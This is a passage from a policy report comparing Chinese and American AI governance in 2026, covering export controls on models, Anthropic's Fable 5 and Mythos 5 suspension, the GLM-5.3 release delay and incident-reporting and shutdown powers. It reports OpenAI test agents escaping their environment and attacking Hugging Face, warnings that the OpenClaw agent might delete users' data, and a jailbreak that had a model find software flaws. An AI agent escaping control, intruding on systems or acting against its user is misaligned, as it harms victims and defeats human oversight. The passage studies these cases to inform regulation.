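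No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the threshold of 10^26 operations. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put the highest total at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that. The size test matters more at present because four Chinese models have passed it since mid-2024, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Many Chinese developers build large models that use only a small part of their network for each task, which reduces the computing power needed but not the number of parameters. But developers choose the number of parameters, so a company could stop at 1.9 trillion to stay below the size threshold.

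The ranking test is the vaguest, since the draft names no ranking body and rankings often differ. It relies on public rankings by "mainstream" testing organizations and large industrial platforms, and a model can qualify on overall performance, a specialized skill, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency. According to Akin, the test applies to a model's position at the time of export, so a company might need a licence in March but not in June because competitors had released better models in between.

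Kimi K3 is an open-weight model with more than two trillion parameters, but its published weights would fall outside the controls because the draft excludes AI technology already in the public domain. Moonshot's private training code would still need a licence. According to ChinaTalk, this gives companies an incentive to rush to release large models before the rules become final.

ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu launched as a closed model, also meets the size test. Baidu could still sell foreigners access without an export licence, since they would receive the model's answers, not its weights. It would need a licence to give the weights to a telephone company in Malaysia, even if it kept the intellectual property. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the ministry's explanation, which distinguishes the main ways of transferring a model abroad.

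| Route abroad for a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use it through an app, website or programming interface | No export licence |
| A lightweight version runs on a customer's own device | No export licence |
| The Chinese company runs it on its own servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
| The company publishes the weights | Automatic licence available |
| A foreign customer receives the weights and runs the model | Ordinary licence |

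The ministry says that exports with an automatic licence can basically go ahead as soon as the company reports them. A company would therefore need an ordinary licence to sell the weights to one bank in Jakarta, but would qualify for an automatic one to publish them worldwide. The sale is much less dangerous, because the bank has a known address and could lose its contract. Unless the final procedures add a check, no official would have to consider whether a newly published model could help a criminal attack a hospital.

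### American controls on chips

American chip controls limit what Chinese developers can train. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of the most powerful chips for training language models and of equipment for making advanced chips (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defines the controlled chips by technical performance. It can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, which cuts the company off from most American technology unless BIS grants a licence.

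In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which revised the chip rules and required licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models. The computing threshold was 10^26 operations, the same figure that MOFCOM chose in 2026. The framework did not cover open-weight models, so an American company could have released its model's weights publicly without a licence. 赛迪智库's *人工智能扩散框架* (2025) summarizes the framework for Chinese officials. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

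The older approach of controlling chips continued. In its report on its work in 2025, BIS described stricter licensing of exports to China and made chipmaking equipment a priority in its coordination with allies, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心, a public agency in Shenzhen. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department put off adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List, 深圳市商务发展促进中心 also reported.

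The controls seem to have reduced the size of Chinese training runs. ChinaTalk says China remains short of computing power compared with the United States, which helps explain why its models pass the two-trillion test but not the test of operations. The shortage may also have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their weights, in which case controls meant to hold back Chinese AI helped to spread it. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* explains that a company with few chips struggles to serve its users while training its next model. Users who download the weights supply their own computing power.

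### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received a government order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. In a statement that day, the company called the order an "export control directive" and said the government had cited national security authorities, but did not name a statute or regulation.

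The order came from the Commerce Department, according to RANE. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, which would explain why the order covered employees at Anthropic's offices. BIS can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, without first publishing a general rule. The order looks like a use of that power, although Anthropic does not describe it that way.

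CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. It had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people and presumably could not sort them by nationality within hours. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need a way to check who their users are.

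Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. The company says the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor flaws that were already known, and said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. The letter gave no specific details and did not identify a defect for Anthropic to fix.

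Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem minor. But even if the jailbreak was dangerous, nationality was a poor way to identify dangerous users. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a British hospital's security team.

By 6 July the Commerce Department had revoked the order, according to the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Center (深圳市商务发展促进中心). Anthropic had said it was working to restore access, and the revocation removed the legal obstacle. The restrictions had lasted less than four weeks.

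Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop an unsafe release, but it wanted a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical evidence. The June order had none of those features, though it worked quickly because the models were closed. If Anthropic had published the weights a week earlier, obeying the order in full would not have kept the models from foreigners.

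### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, announced GLM-5.3 and said that, for safety reasons, it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights. It planned to test the model further and strengthen its protections, while giving selected security partners access in controlled environments.

By Z.ai's own figures, the model had become very good at finding software flaws. It scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). It was weaker at turning flaws into attacks, completing 130 attack-development tasks in a six-hour test, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. The model was built on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, and the improvement came from further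 training, including practice on hacking tasks in controlled environments.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. The delay itself was less unusual, because a month earlier Moonshot had planned to publish Kimi K3's weights up to 11 days after launching the model as a service.

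None of China's published AI rules required Z.ai to wait, and Announcement 48 was still two months away. The filing and security assessment apply to public services, not to the publication of weights. TC260's framework is guidance, and the industry's safety commitments, which Zhipu signed, require only "appropriate" measures on open-source projects. The ethics-review measures could have covered the research, but the reviewing would have fallen mainly to the company's own committee.

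Officials may have influenced the decision informally. Trivium China named Z.ai (Zhipu) among the companies that MOFCOM was consulting in July about export controls, so the company's managers knew that the government was thinking about weights. A company in that position might delay a release to show that it can regulate itself, but there is no public evidence that anyone told Z.ai to do so.

As far as the public record shows, Z.ai alone chose the length of the delay, the security partners and the standard for release. Nobody outside the company had the authority to extend the two weeks if the results were bad.

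The delay could still do some good, because every flaw that maintainers repair before the weights are published is one fewer for attackers to use. Z.ai said its GLM models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. The safeguards Z.ai added are less likely to last. The company admitted that it could not control how people modify or use the model after publishing the weights.

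Announcement 48 would probably not have changed the outcome. At 700 billion parameters, GLM-5.3 is well under the size limit, and its training almost certainly fell short of 10^26 operations. It might have needed a licence because of its rank in a specialized skill, or under the entry on discovering software flaws. But Z.ai was planning an open release, so under the draft it could have sought an automatic licence and published the weights on the first day without any government safety review.

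The United States had no rule for this case either. An American developer of a similar open model could have joined the voluntary tests under the June 2026 order or declined.

### Should governments restrict open weights?

Supporters of open weights in China see them as good for business and diplomacy. Graham Webster, writing for Tech Policy Press, thinks foreigners who build on Chinese models may come to view China more favorably and buy Chinese cloud services. He adds that cheap, capable models undercut American companies' high prices. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* describes the spread of Chinese technical standards to developing countries as another benefit.

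Restrictions would also create problems for foreign users. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, expects uncertainty for Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek or Alibaba models. A company can keep running a model it has downloaded, but it cannot be sure later versions will be available.

The main argument for restrictions is that publication is irreversible. Opponents reply that a restriction achieves little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. This reply is strong for a model that only matches other open models, but weaker for the first open model to reach a new level of skill, because companies that run closed models at that level monitor their use and can cut off a criminal's account. GLM-5.3 was between the two cases, with an advantage in finding flaws but a clear disadvantage in exploiting them.

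The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance", which would let companies publish most models freely and hold back only the most dangerous. Concordia AI headlined its analysis of Announcement 48 "not the end of open weight", which fits the draft's generous treatment of open releases. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they began to rival closed ones. American officials can restrict how American companies use a Chinese model, but they have no practical way to withdraw it from everyone else.

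### Safety measures or tools of competition

MOFCOM presents Announcement 48 as a safety measure. According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry's spokesperson warned that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use AI-written malware against critical infrastructure, and said the controls would keep AI under human control. Some entries in the draft fit that description well, including two that a government interested only in profits would have little reason to include. One would ban exports of AI that rewrites malicious code to avoid detection. The other would ban exports of technology for making certain pathogens more dangerous, and National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the exemptions for other biomedical platforms do not apply to this technology.

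The rest of the list looks more like industrial policy, since it also covers solar panels and gene therapy, two more industries in which Chinese companies are strong. The Hong Kong outlet HK01, in *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), welcomes the draft as protection for the nation's "family assets" and as leverage against American chip controls. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that Beijing was signaling that it would not stand still just because relations with the West were steadier.

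Two details of the controls support the competitive reading more strongly than any commentary does. First, MOFCOM promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That makes sense for trade secrets, which lose value with age, but a tool for attacking power stations is still dangerous after a better one exists. Second, the ranking test counts a top-ten place for safety as a reason to require a licence, although safety makes a model more valuable and hardly makes it more dangerous.

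Other parts of the draft fit both readings. When foreigners use a model through a Chinese company's service, the company keeps its secrets and can cut off anyone who abuses the model. The automatic licence for open releases fits neither reading very well, since it lets a company give away its technology and give up control over misuse. The most likely explanation is that Beijing values the worldwide spread of Chinese models more than keeping the technology secret or controlling misuse.

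China's leaders may not accept a distinction between trade policy and security. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security". On that view, guarding a leading company's source code is by definition a security measure. American negotiators would probably achieve little by accusing Beijing of disguising trade policy as security.

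American controls have equally mixed purposes. Limiting Chinese developers' access to chips may delay a dangerous Chinese model, but it also protects the American lead, and BIS does not have to say which result it values more. The June directive began with a concern about safeguards, yet it treated users differently by nationality.

Each government also reacts to the other. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its lists. Ten days later, MOFCOM released several announcements. *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* (Cui, 2025) describes this sequence. The reported talks on Chinese model controls came less than four weeks after the order against Anthropic, although the timing alone does not prove that one led to the other. A Lawfare article argues that tighter American controls backfire, because Chinese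 companies short of resources depend more on their government and follow its priorities more closely.

The evidence so far suggests that the controls in both countries are better designed to limit who gets a technology than to make it safe. Licensing can stop a foreign company from getting a model's weights, but it does not address the risk that a model escapes from a laboratory in either country.

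## Incident response, penalties and powers to stop a system

Filing and export licensing apply before an AI system does damage. Afterward, a government has to learn about the damage, decide whether to punish someone and, if the system is still running, get it turned off. Each step needs its own legal power. For example, a state office might receive a report within a day but have no authority to act on it. A regulator that can close a website might hear about a dangerous model only from the newspapers.

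China has shorter reporting deadlines than the United States and broader power to shut down a service. Neither country has clearly authorized any official to stop an unreleased agent, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### AI in the National Emergency Response Plan

In February 2025 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new National Emergency Response Plan. It listed "artificial intelligence security" among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", along with earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, meaning events on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse.

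The plan's definitions give that reading less support. The text in Zhengzhou Daily (2025) sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to public security such as terrorism. It lists cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents among the accidents, along with oil spills and nuclear accidents, but does not name AI in any of the four classes.

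The lists give only the main examples, so an AI incident could still qualify. Officials would probably classify it by its effects. If an agent brought down a power company's network, they would treat it as an accident, and if someone used a model to make a pathogen, the health authorities would take over. Officials could therefore send engineers to a blackout without first deciding whether it counts as an AI incident. But those engineers may know nothing about the model that caused it, and the classification does not make anyone responsible for finding and stopping that model.

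The plan covers sudden events that cause or could cause serious harm to society. In principle, officials could therefore act against a model that had escaped its developer's control but had not yet caused harm.

China's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases, which officials have used for natural disasters, severe accidents and epidemics:

1. Prevention and preparedness, such as deciding in advance who will call whom.
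2. Monitoring and early warning.
3. Response and rescue.
4. Recovery and reconstruction, including lessons for the next emergency.

In June 2026, the State Council issued a plan for the emergency system through 2030 that emphasizes the first phase more. The plan aims to shift the system toward "pre-emptive prevention", according to Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026), but its stated tasks are workplace safety and disaster relief.

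### TC260's emergency guidance

In September 2025, TC260 issued practice guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI. Under the guidelines, a company that runs an AI service should set up an incident response team, hold drills and keep its test questions up to date. It should also monitor the model's inputs, outputs and parameters in real time, with automatic alerts. When something goes wrong, it should grade the incident, contain the damage by suspending the service or retraining the model, and notify regulators if the incident is significant. Afterwards it should audit its response.

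AI Safety in China groups the incidents into harmful content, data security breaches, and cyberattacks such as tampering with a model. A company grades each incident on a four-level scale, based on the importance of the service or data affected, the loss to the business and the harm to society. For example, AI misinformation that threatens national security on a large scale falls in the most serious level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data falls in the second most serious.

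The guidelines refer only briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks and do not mention loss of control or help with weapons. They class a model's sharing of hacking techniques as a content incident, along with forbidden political speech. That makes sense if the text itself is the harm, since the company can delete the answer and retrain the model, but it is less useful if someone has already used the answer to break into a hospital's computers.

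The guidelines create habits that could help in a worse emergency. A company that has practiced suspending its chatbot over a data leak will probably suspend it faster for other reasons too. But TC260 cannot punish a company that never holds a drill, so the enforceable duties come from cybersecurity law.

### Reporting deadlines in China

The CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025 and added a timetable for reporting. According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), they create no new substantive obligations, because the Cybersecurity Law and China's data laws already required companies to report.

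| Who has the incident | First report | If the incident is in the top two of four levels |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | Within 1 hour, to the agency that protects the sector and to the police | That agency tells the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
| Central government body | Within 2 hours, to its own cyberspace office | The office tells the national CAC within 1 hour |
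| Any other network operator | Within 4 hours, to the provincial CAC | The provincial office tells the national CAC within 1 hour |

Incidents at the lowest level do not require a report. An incident requires one if, for example, it involves the personal information of more than a million people, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025).

Because few companies understand an attack within four hours, the measures let them begin with the basic facts: what happened, when, how much damage it did and what the company has done so far. The company then has 24 hours to add the likely cause, possible attackers and expected harm. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, it must send a full analysis that includes who was responsible. Companies' contracts with outside security and maintenance firms must also require those firms to notify them of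 incidents, according to China Law Library's translation of the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*.

A late or false report that leads to serious harm brings a heavier penalty. A company that took proper precautions and reported on time may get a lighter penalty or none, which gives companies a reason to report promptly.

The measures define an incident as harm to networks, information systems or data that also hurts the country, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, a mistake or a software flaw, whether or not AI was involved. A company whose shopping agent exposes 1.2 million customers' records has four hours to report it. The measures do not require a report if a chatbot gives someone working instructions for growing a pathogen, because no network was harmed.

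### Fines under the amended Cybersecurity Law

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. For AI developers, the amendment matters mainly because it raises the fines for poor security. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) translates the full text, including these fines for an ordinary network operator under Article 61:

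| What happened | Fine for the company, in yuan | Fine for each responsible manager or employee, in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| It failed to protect its network | 10,000 to 50,000, or only a warning | None |
| It also refused to correct the problem, or endangered cybersecurity | 50,000 to 500,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| The failure had severe consequences, such as a large data leak | 500,000 to 2 million | 50,000 to 200,000 |
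| The consequences were particularly severe, such as critical infrastructure losing a major function | 2 million to 10 million | 200,000 to 1 million |

The article also punishes companies that fail to report an incident. Operators of critical infrastructure face higher fines in the first two rows and the same fines in the last two.

The Library of Congress gives the maximum fine as 10 million yuan (about $1.43 million) for operators of critical infrastructure and 2 million yuan for everyone else. But the translated text applies the higher maximum to both groups if the consequences are bad enough, so an AI company whose security failure blacked out a city could apparently be fined the full 10 million.

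Even the highest Chinese fine would not worry a large developer much. It is about 0.3 percent of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which the main duties in the American state laws begin. The fines on individuals may have more effect, because a security manager who could be personally fined a million yuan (about $143,000) has a strong reason to object to a careless test.

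The law is more explicit about closing a service that spreads prohibited content than about closing one with dangerously poor security. Article 61 lets officials order a company to correct a security failure, but it does not mention suspending the business. Article 69 covers companies that fail to remove prohibited information, keep records of it and report it. It expressly lets officials fine such a company up to 10 million yuan, suspend its business, close its website or app, and revoke its license.

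Article 21 of the 2023 measures on generative AI partly fills this gap by letting regulators order a provider to suspend its service if a violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it. But the measures do not cover models that a company keeps for internal use.

The amendment also extends the law's reach abroad. The new Article 77 applies to foreigners who endanger China's cybersecurity in any way, whereas the old text applied to those who attacked its critical infrastructure. If the consequences are serious, the Ministry of Public Security and other agencies can freeze the offenders' assets.

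### What Chinese regulators have punished

Chinese regulators have often punished AI companies, but over content, labels and paperwork. In February 2025 the CAC made AI misuse a central target of that year's campaign against online misconduct. *China targets AI misuse in 2025 cyberspace cleanup initiative* (Guo and Fu, 2025) reported plans to enforce labeling and penalize people who used AI to spread misinformation or manipulate public opinion through paid commenters. By June the CAC said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and acted against about 3,700 accounts.

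The campaign of April 2026 had a wider list of targets, including missing filings, weak security reviews, poor control of training data, missing labels and harmful false information. The market regulator also published cases that year against businesses that used DeepSeek's name without permission or advertised a "ChatGPT Chinese Version". Legal 500 expects penalties for failing to file to increase.

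None of the enforcement that Legal 500 describes concerned a weapon, an AI-driven attack on infrastructure or a system that escaped human control. Chinese officials may not have had such a case, so this does not prove that they would ignore one. But the officials who carry out these campaigns have mostly dealt with rumors, fake products and unlabeled videos.

Private lawsuits may matter more for agents. In a case about false information from an AI search tool, a Chinese court held that a company could not defend itself simply by pointing to the AI's autonomy. In a separate case about a chatbot's false statements, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI system has no legal personality and that its provider is liable if the provider was at fault. Neither case was about hacking, but a company whose agent broke into a customer's computers could therefore expect a Chinese court to ask what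 precautions it had taken.

### The OpenClaw warnings

OpenClaw, the agent that spread through China in early 2026, tested how quickly officials could respond to a system already in wide use. In February, the industry ministry warned of "relatively high security risks" in some versions. It worried that an agent that runs continuously and makes its own decisions could take unauthorized actions if it was misled by an instruction, badly configured or hijacked.

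In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, warned about malicious plugins and said that OpenClaw might misunderstand its user and delete emails or core production data. Zhang and colleagues call this a limited but real instance of an AI acting against its user's intentions. That describes the danger fairly, but CNCERT was warning of a possible loss and did not report an actual one.

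A week later, the Ministry of State Security issued a guide that focused more on the agent's potential to spread misinformation. Central regulators also restricted the use of OpenClaw at state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security.

AI Safety in China says that people forwarded a *People's Daily* report on the CNCERT warning more than 100,000 times on WeChat. CNCERT then wrote separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers.

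Early warning worked well in this case, as officials found out about the problems and told the public within weeks. Stopping the system was a much easier test than it looks, because the state restricted OpenClaw inside its own offices and companies, much as any employer can ban an app from work computers. OpenClaw is open-source software, so an order to its developer would not have removed the copies people had already installed.

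The AI Industry Alliance focused on the companies that host OpenClaw. It tested the security of their cloud services and told organizations to monitor their agents in real time and shut them down as soon as a risk appeared. A cloud provider can switch off thousands of copies at once, which the software's author cannot do and government guidance cannot achieve. The alliance's instructions were voluntary, but a regulator that wanted a binding power to halt open-source agents would do well to start with the same companies.

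### American deadlines, fines and the FTC

The American rules on reporting AI incidents come from the states. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond, such as the police. From 1 January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. An Illinois law that takes effect the same day will also require incident reports and allow the state to seek fines.

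California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million, and New York can seek up to $3 million for a repeat violation, according to Zhang and colleagues. California's maximum is a little below China's 10 million yuan, and New York's is about twice China's. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, New York's maximum is 0.6 percent of that revenue, and a developer might spend more than $3 million on a few days of training.

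SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as loss of control or tampering with model weights if someone is injured or killed. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that steals passwords from a dozen companies might meet none of these conditions, which helps explain why California officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold.

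As a result, no state issued a fine for failing to report the most serious known escape by an AI agent. New York and Illinois could not have acted either, because their laws were not yet in force.

Chinese and American deadlines apply to different kinds of incident report. A Chinese power company has one hour to report an incident because officials want to protect the network, whatever caused the damage. A Californian developer may have 15 days, but its report is about the model and could contain the information another developer needs to prevent the same failure. China's system is better for containing an attack, but officials could learn more about frontier AI from California's if its reporting threshold were lower.

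At the federal level, the FTC has the broadest power to investigate a developer's conduct toward the public. It can demand documents and sworn answers, sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and ask a court for an injunction. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but a company that violates an earlier order or a specific FTC rule can face fines of more than $50,000 per violation.

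In a 2021 settlement, the FTC also required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models it had built from customers' pictures. A similar settlement could remove a frontier model from use, but the FTC would first need evidence of a deceptive or unfair practice, then months to negotiate or litigate. It would have difficulty bringing such a case against a developer that had honestly described a dangerous agent.

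The FTC began an inquiry into AI developers in 2026. An inquiry lets the FTC gather information but imposes no penalty itself, though it can lead to a lawsuit or a settlement. It could also uncover incidents that the state laws miss, because the FTC can ask about events that injured nobody.

### An agent breaks out before release

The events of July 2026 broadly resembled the following hypothetical case. A developer is testing an agent it has never offered to the public. The agent leaves its test environment and enters two outside companies' computers without permission. The developer finds out two days later, when one of the companies traces the intrusion.

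If this happened in China, the two victims would have four hours after noticing serious damage to tell the provincial CAC, or one hour to tell the police and the responsible agency if they ran critical infrastructure. The developer's duty is less clear. The reporting measures seem to be written for owners of damaged networks, and the developer's network may be working normally. However, the measures also require network operators to report possible crimes to the police immediately, and a developer would be unwise to assume that its agent's break-in did not qualify. TC260's emergency guidelines would not resolve this, because they cover companies that provide a service and this agent is not yet a service.

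In California, the developer would have to decide whether the break-in was a critical safety incident. If nobody was hurt, it could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. From 2027 it would have to make the same decision under New York's similar law, which may not cover the event either. The Super Intelligence Force has demanded immediate disclosure of incidents, but no statute supports the demand. The victims would probably learn of the attack before any government did.

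In both systems, the reporting deadline starts only when the company learns of the incident. A four-hour deadline therefore achieves little if the developer does not notice what its agents are doing, as happened at OpenAI in July. Real-time monitoring, which TC260 recommends for public services, would be at least as valuable inside a laboratory.

Finding an agency to investigate would be easier. Chinese police can investigate a computer intrusion, and the CAC can examine the developer's security. In the United States, the Justice Department could open a criminal case, but the federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization, so prosecutors might have nobody to charge if no employee intended the break-in. CAISI has the skill to study the agent's behavior but can do so only if the developer agrees.

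The power to order a halt is the weakest part of both systems. A Chinese regulator could order the developer to correct its security failure and fine it for refusing. That order might well include turning off the agent, though Article 61 does not say so. Closing a website would not stop an agent that runs without one. In practice, a Chinese developer that needs the CAC's cooperation for its next filing would probably turn off the agent if the CAC telephoned and asked. If the agent threatened serious harm to the public, officials could also treat the event as an emergency under the national plan.

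An American official would have fewer powers to stop a system. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic cut off access by foreign nationals, but a similar order would not stop American engineers from running an agent in their own laboratory. The FTC would have to go to court. Prosecutors could ask a judge for a warrant to seize the developer's computers, but that might not stop software that had already copied itself elsewhere. In July, the decision to stop the agents was essentially OpenAI's.

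The problem is harder if the victims are in the other country. Suppose an American developer's agent entered a hospital network in Shanghai. Article 77 would let China hold the developer liable and, if the consequences were serious, freeze its assets in China. But the hospital would need to know what the agent did, and the reports due under both countries' deadlines go to domestic officials. The bilateral incident channel would be the natural way to pass on a warning.

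| Power | Legal basis | Maximum penalty | Known use on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require reports of cyber incidents (China) | Cybersecurity Law and the 2025 reporting measures | 10 million yuan for a company, 1 million for an individual | Legal 500 describes no case |
| Require reports of AI incidents (California) | SB 53 | $1 million | Officials placed the Hugging Face attack below the threshold |
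| Require reports of AI incidents (New York) | RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | Not in force until 2027 |
| Require reports of AI incidents (Illinois) | SB 315 | A fine | Not in force until 2027 |
| Punish forbidden content (China) | Cybersecurity Law, Article 69, and the CAC's AI rules | 10 million yuan, closure and loss of license | Campaigns in 2025 and 2026, with more than 3,500 products affected by June 2025 |
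| Punish deception (United States) | FTC Act | Over $50,000 for each violation of an order | Deletion of Everalbum's models in 2021; inquiry in 2026 |
| Suspend a public AI service (China) | Interim measures on generative AI, Article 21 | Suspension | Part of the CAC's general enforcement; no catastrophic-risk case in Legal 500's account |
| Cut off foreign users (United States) | Export controls | Loss of access | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for under four weeks in 2026 |
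| Stop an unreleased agent (China) | No express power; orders to correct security failures come closest | 10 million yuan | None known |
| Stop an unreleased agent (United States) | No express power; a court order or warrant comes closest | Depends on the court | None known |

### Should China put safety frameworks into its emergency system?

Zhang and colleagues propose to fill part of this gap by adding company safety frameworks to China's emergency system. They compare the idea to a building code, which prevents fires, rather than a fire escape, which helps people after one starts. Frameworks would belong in the system's first phase, prevention. Regular tests for dangerous abilities would belong in the second, and the researchers compare these to the instruments that China's earthquake agency uses to give early warning.

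The proposal would use the existing filing procedure. A company's filing documents would have to include a framework with several thresholds above the model's current abilities, and its tests would have to cover catastrophic risks as well as the usual 31 risks. The government could require companies to run Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests and report the results. It could let each company choose its own thresholds, as California does, or prescribe a safeguard for each level of danger.

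For example, a Hangzhou company might file a chatbot that solves 20 percent of a set of difficult hacking tasks. In its framework, the company could promise to restrict the hacking functions to customers whose identity it had checked once a model solved 50 percent. If a later model reached 48 percent, the CAC would know that the threshold was close and could ask whether the identity checks worked.

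This makes good use of a procedure companies already follow and would not need a new agency. It also fits what Chinese leaders have asked for. A 2025 State Council white paper called for "tiered management" and a "rapid, effective response" to risks from new technologies such as AI. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' model AI law is a proposal by scholars. A 2026 outline of its fourth version would have developers of foundation models and agents monitor for catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and prepare for emergencies.

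The researchers acknowledge several limits. A framework works best against dangers that people can foresee and measure. A company that tests its own model may report too little, and a government that writes the tests may make them too rigid. The response and recovery phases would need further measures.

The biggest problem is that companies file just before a public launch, so a framework submitted with the filing could arrive after the dangerous part of development. The agent in the hard case would have broken out before its developer filed anything. The proposal can handle this if regulators require testing at set intervals during development, which the researchers recommend in general terms, and if a statute extends the duty to internal models. The CAC's current rules on generative AI would not be enough.

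Who sets the thresholds also matters more than the researchers suggest by treating the options evenly. If companies choose, a reckless one can set its thresholds too high to have any effect. Government thresholds would avoid this, but TC260 would have to revise them almost as often as developers improve their models. A reasonable compromise would be for the government to set a few baseline thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control and let companies add stricter ones.

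The threat of punishment can also discourage engineers from being honest after an accident. The researchers recommend "blameless" reviews, in which engineers can describe their mistakes without fear of punishment. China's reporting measures, however, require an account of who was responsible, and Article 61 allows large personal fines. The promise of leniency for prompt reporting reduces this conflict but does not remove it, because engineers cannot know beforehand whether officials will grant it. Aviation authorities in many countries address a similar problem by keeping safety investigations separate from punishment, and China could do the same for AI.

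Frameworks would still not settle who can stop a model once it has escaped. The researchers suggest that companies restrict even internal access to a critically dangerous model, and that cloud providers watch for signs of an AI copying itself and cut off the hardware it is using. The second measure would probably matter most for an agent that has left its developer's servers. It would require a legal duty on cloud providers, an official with the authority to order a shutdown at any hour, and a way to reach providers abroad.

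## Talks between Beijing and Washington, and the wider forums

In September 2026 the Chinese and US governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. If an American developer's AI agent broke into a hospital network in Shanghai, for example, US officials would have to warn Chinese officials. Two months later, neither government had said publicly who would receive a warning or which incidents would justify one.

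### What they agreed in 2023 and 2024

China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, through misuse or a failure of human control, and promised to study those risks together. The declaration imposed no obligations on developers, which made it easy for rivals to sign.

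American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first official talks on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch. Washington sent technical experts, led by White House and State Department officials, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw AI as one part of a steadier relationship, much as it had treated climate change, and gave the CAC, MIIT and other agencies with relevant expertise only a supporting role. The talks ended without a joint statement, and Chinese officials used them partly to protest against American technology restrictions.

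In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment does not cover AI that detects missile launches or advises a commander, and neither government offered a way to verify it. But it is specific enough that a clear violation would be easy to describe.

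The talks then lapsed. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a newspaper report from May 2026, quotes someone who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue them and said it was not "particularly interested".

### Two versions of the 2026 agreements

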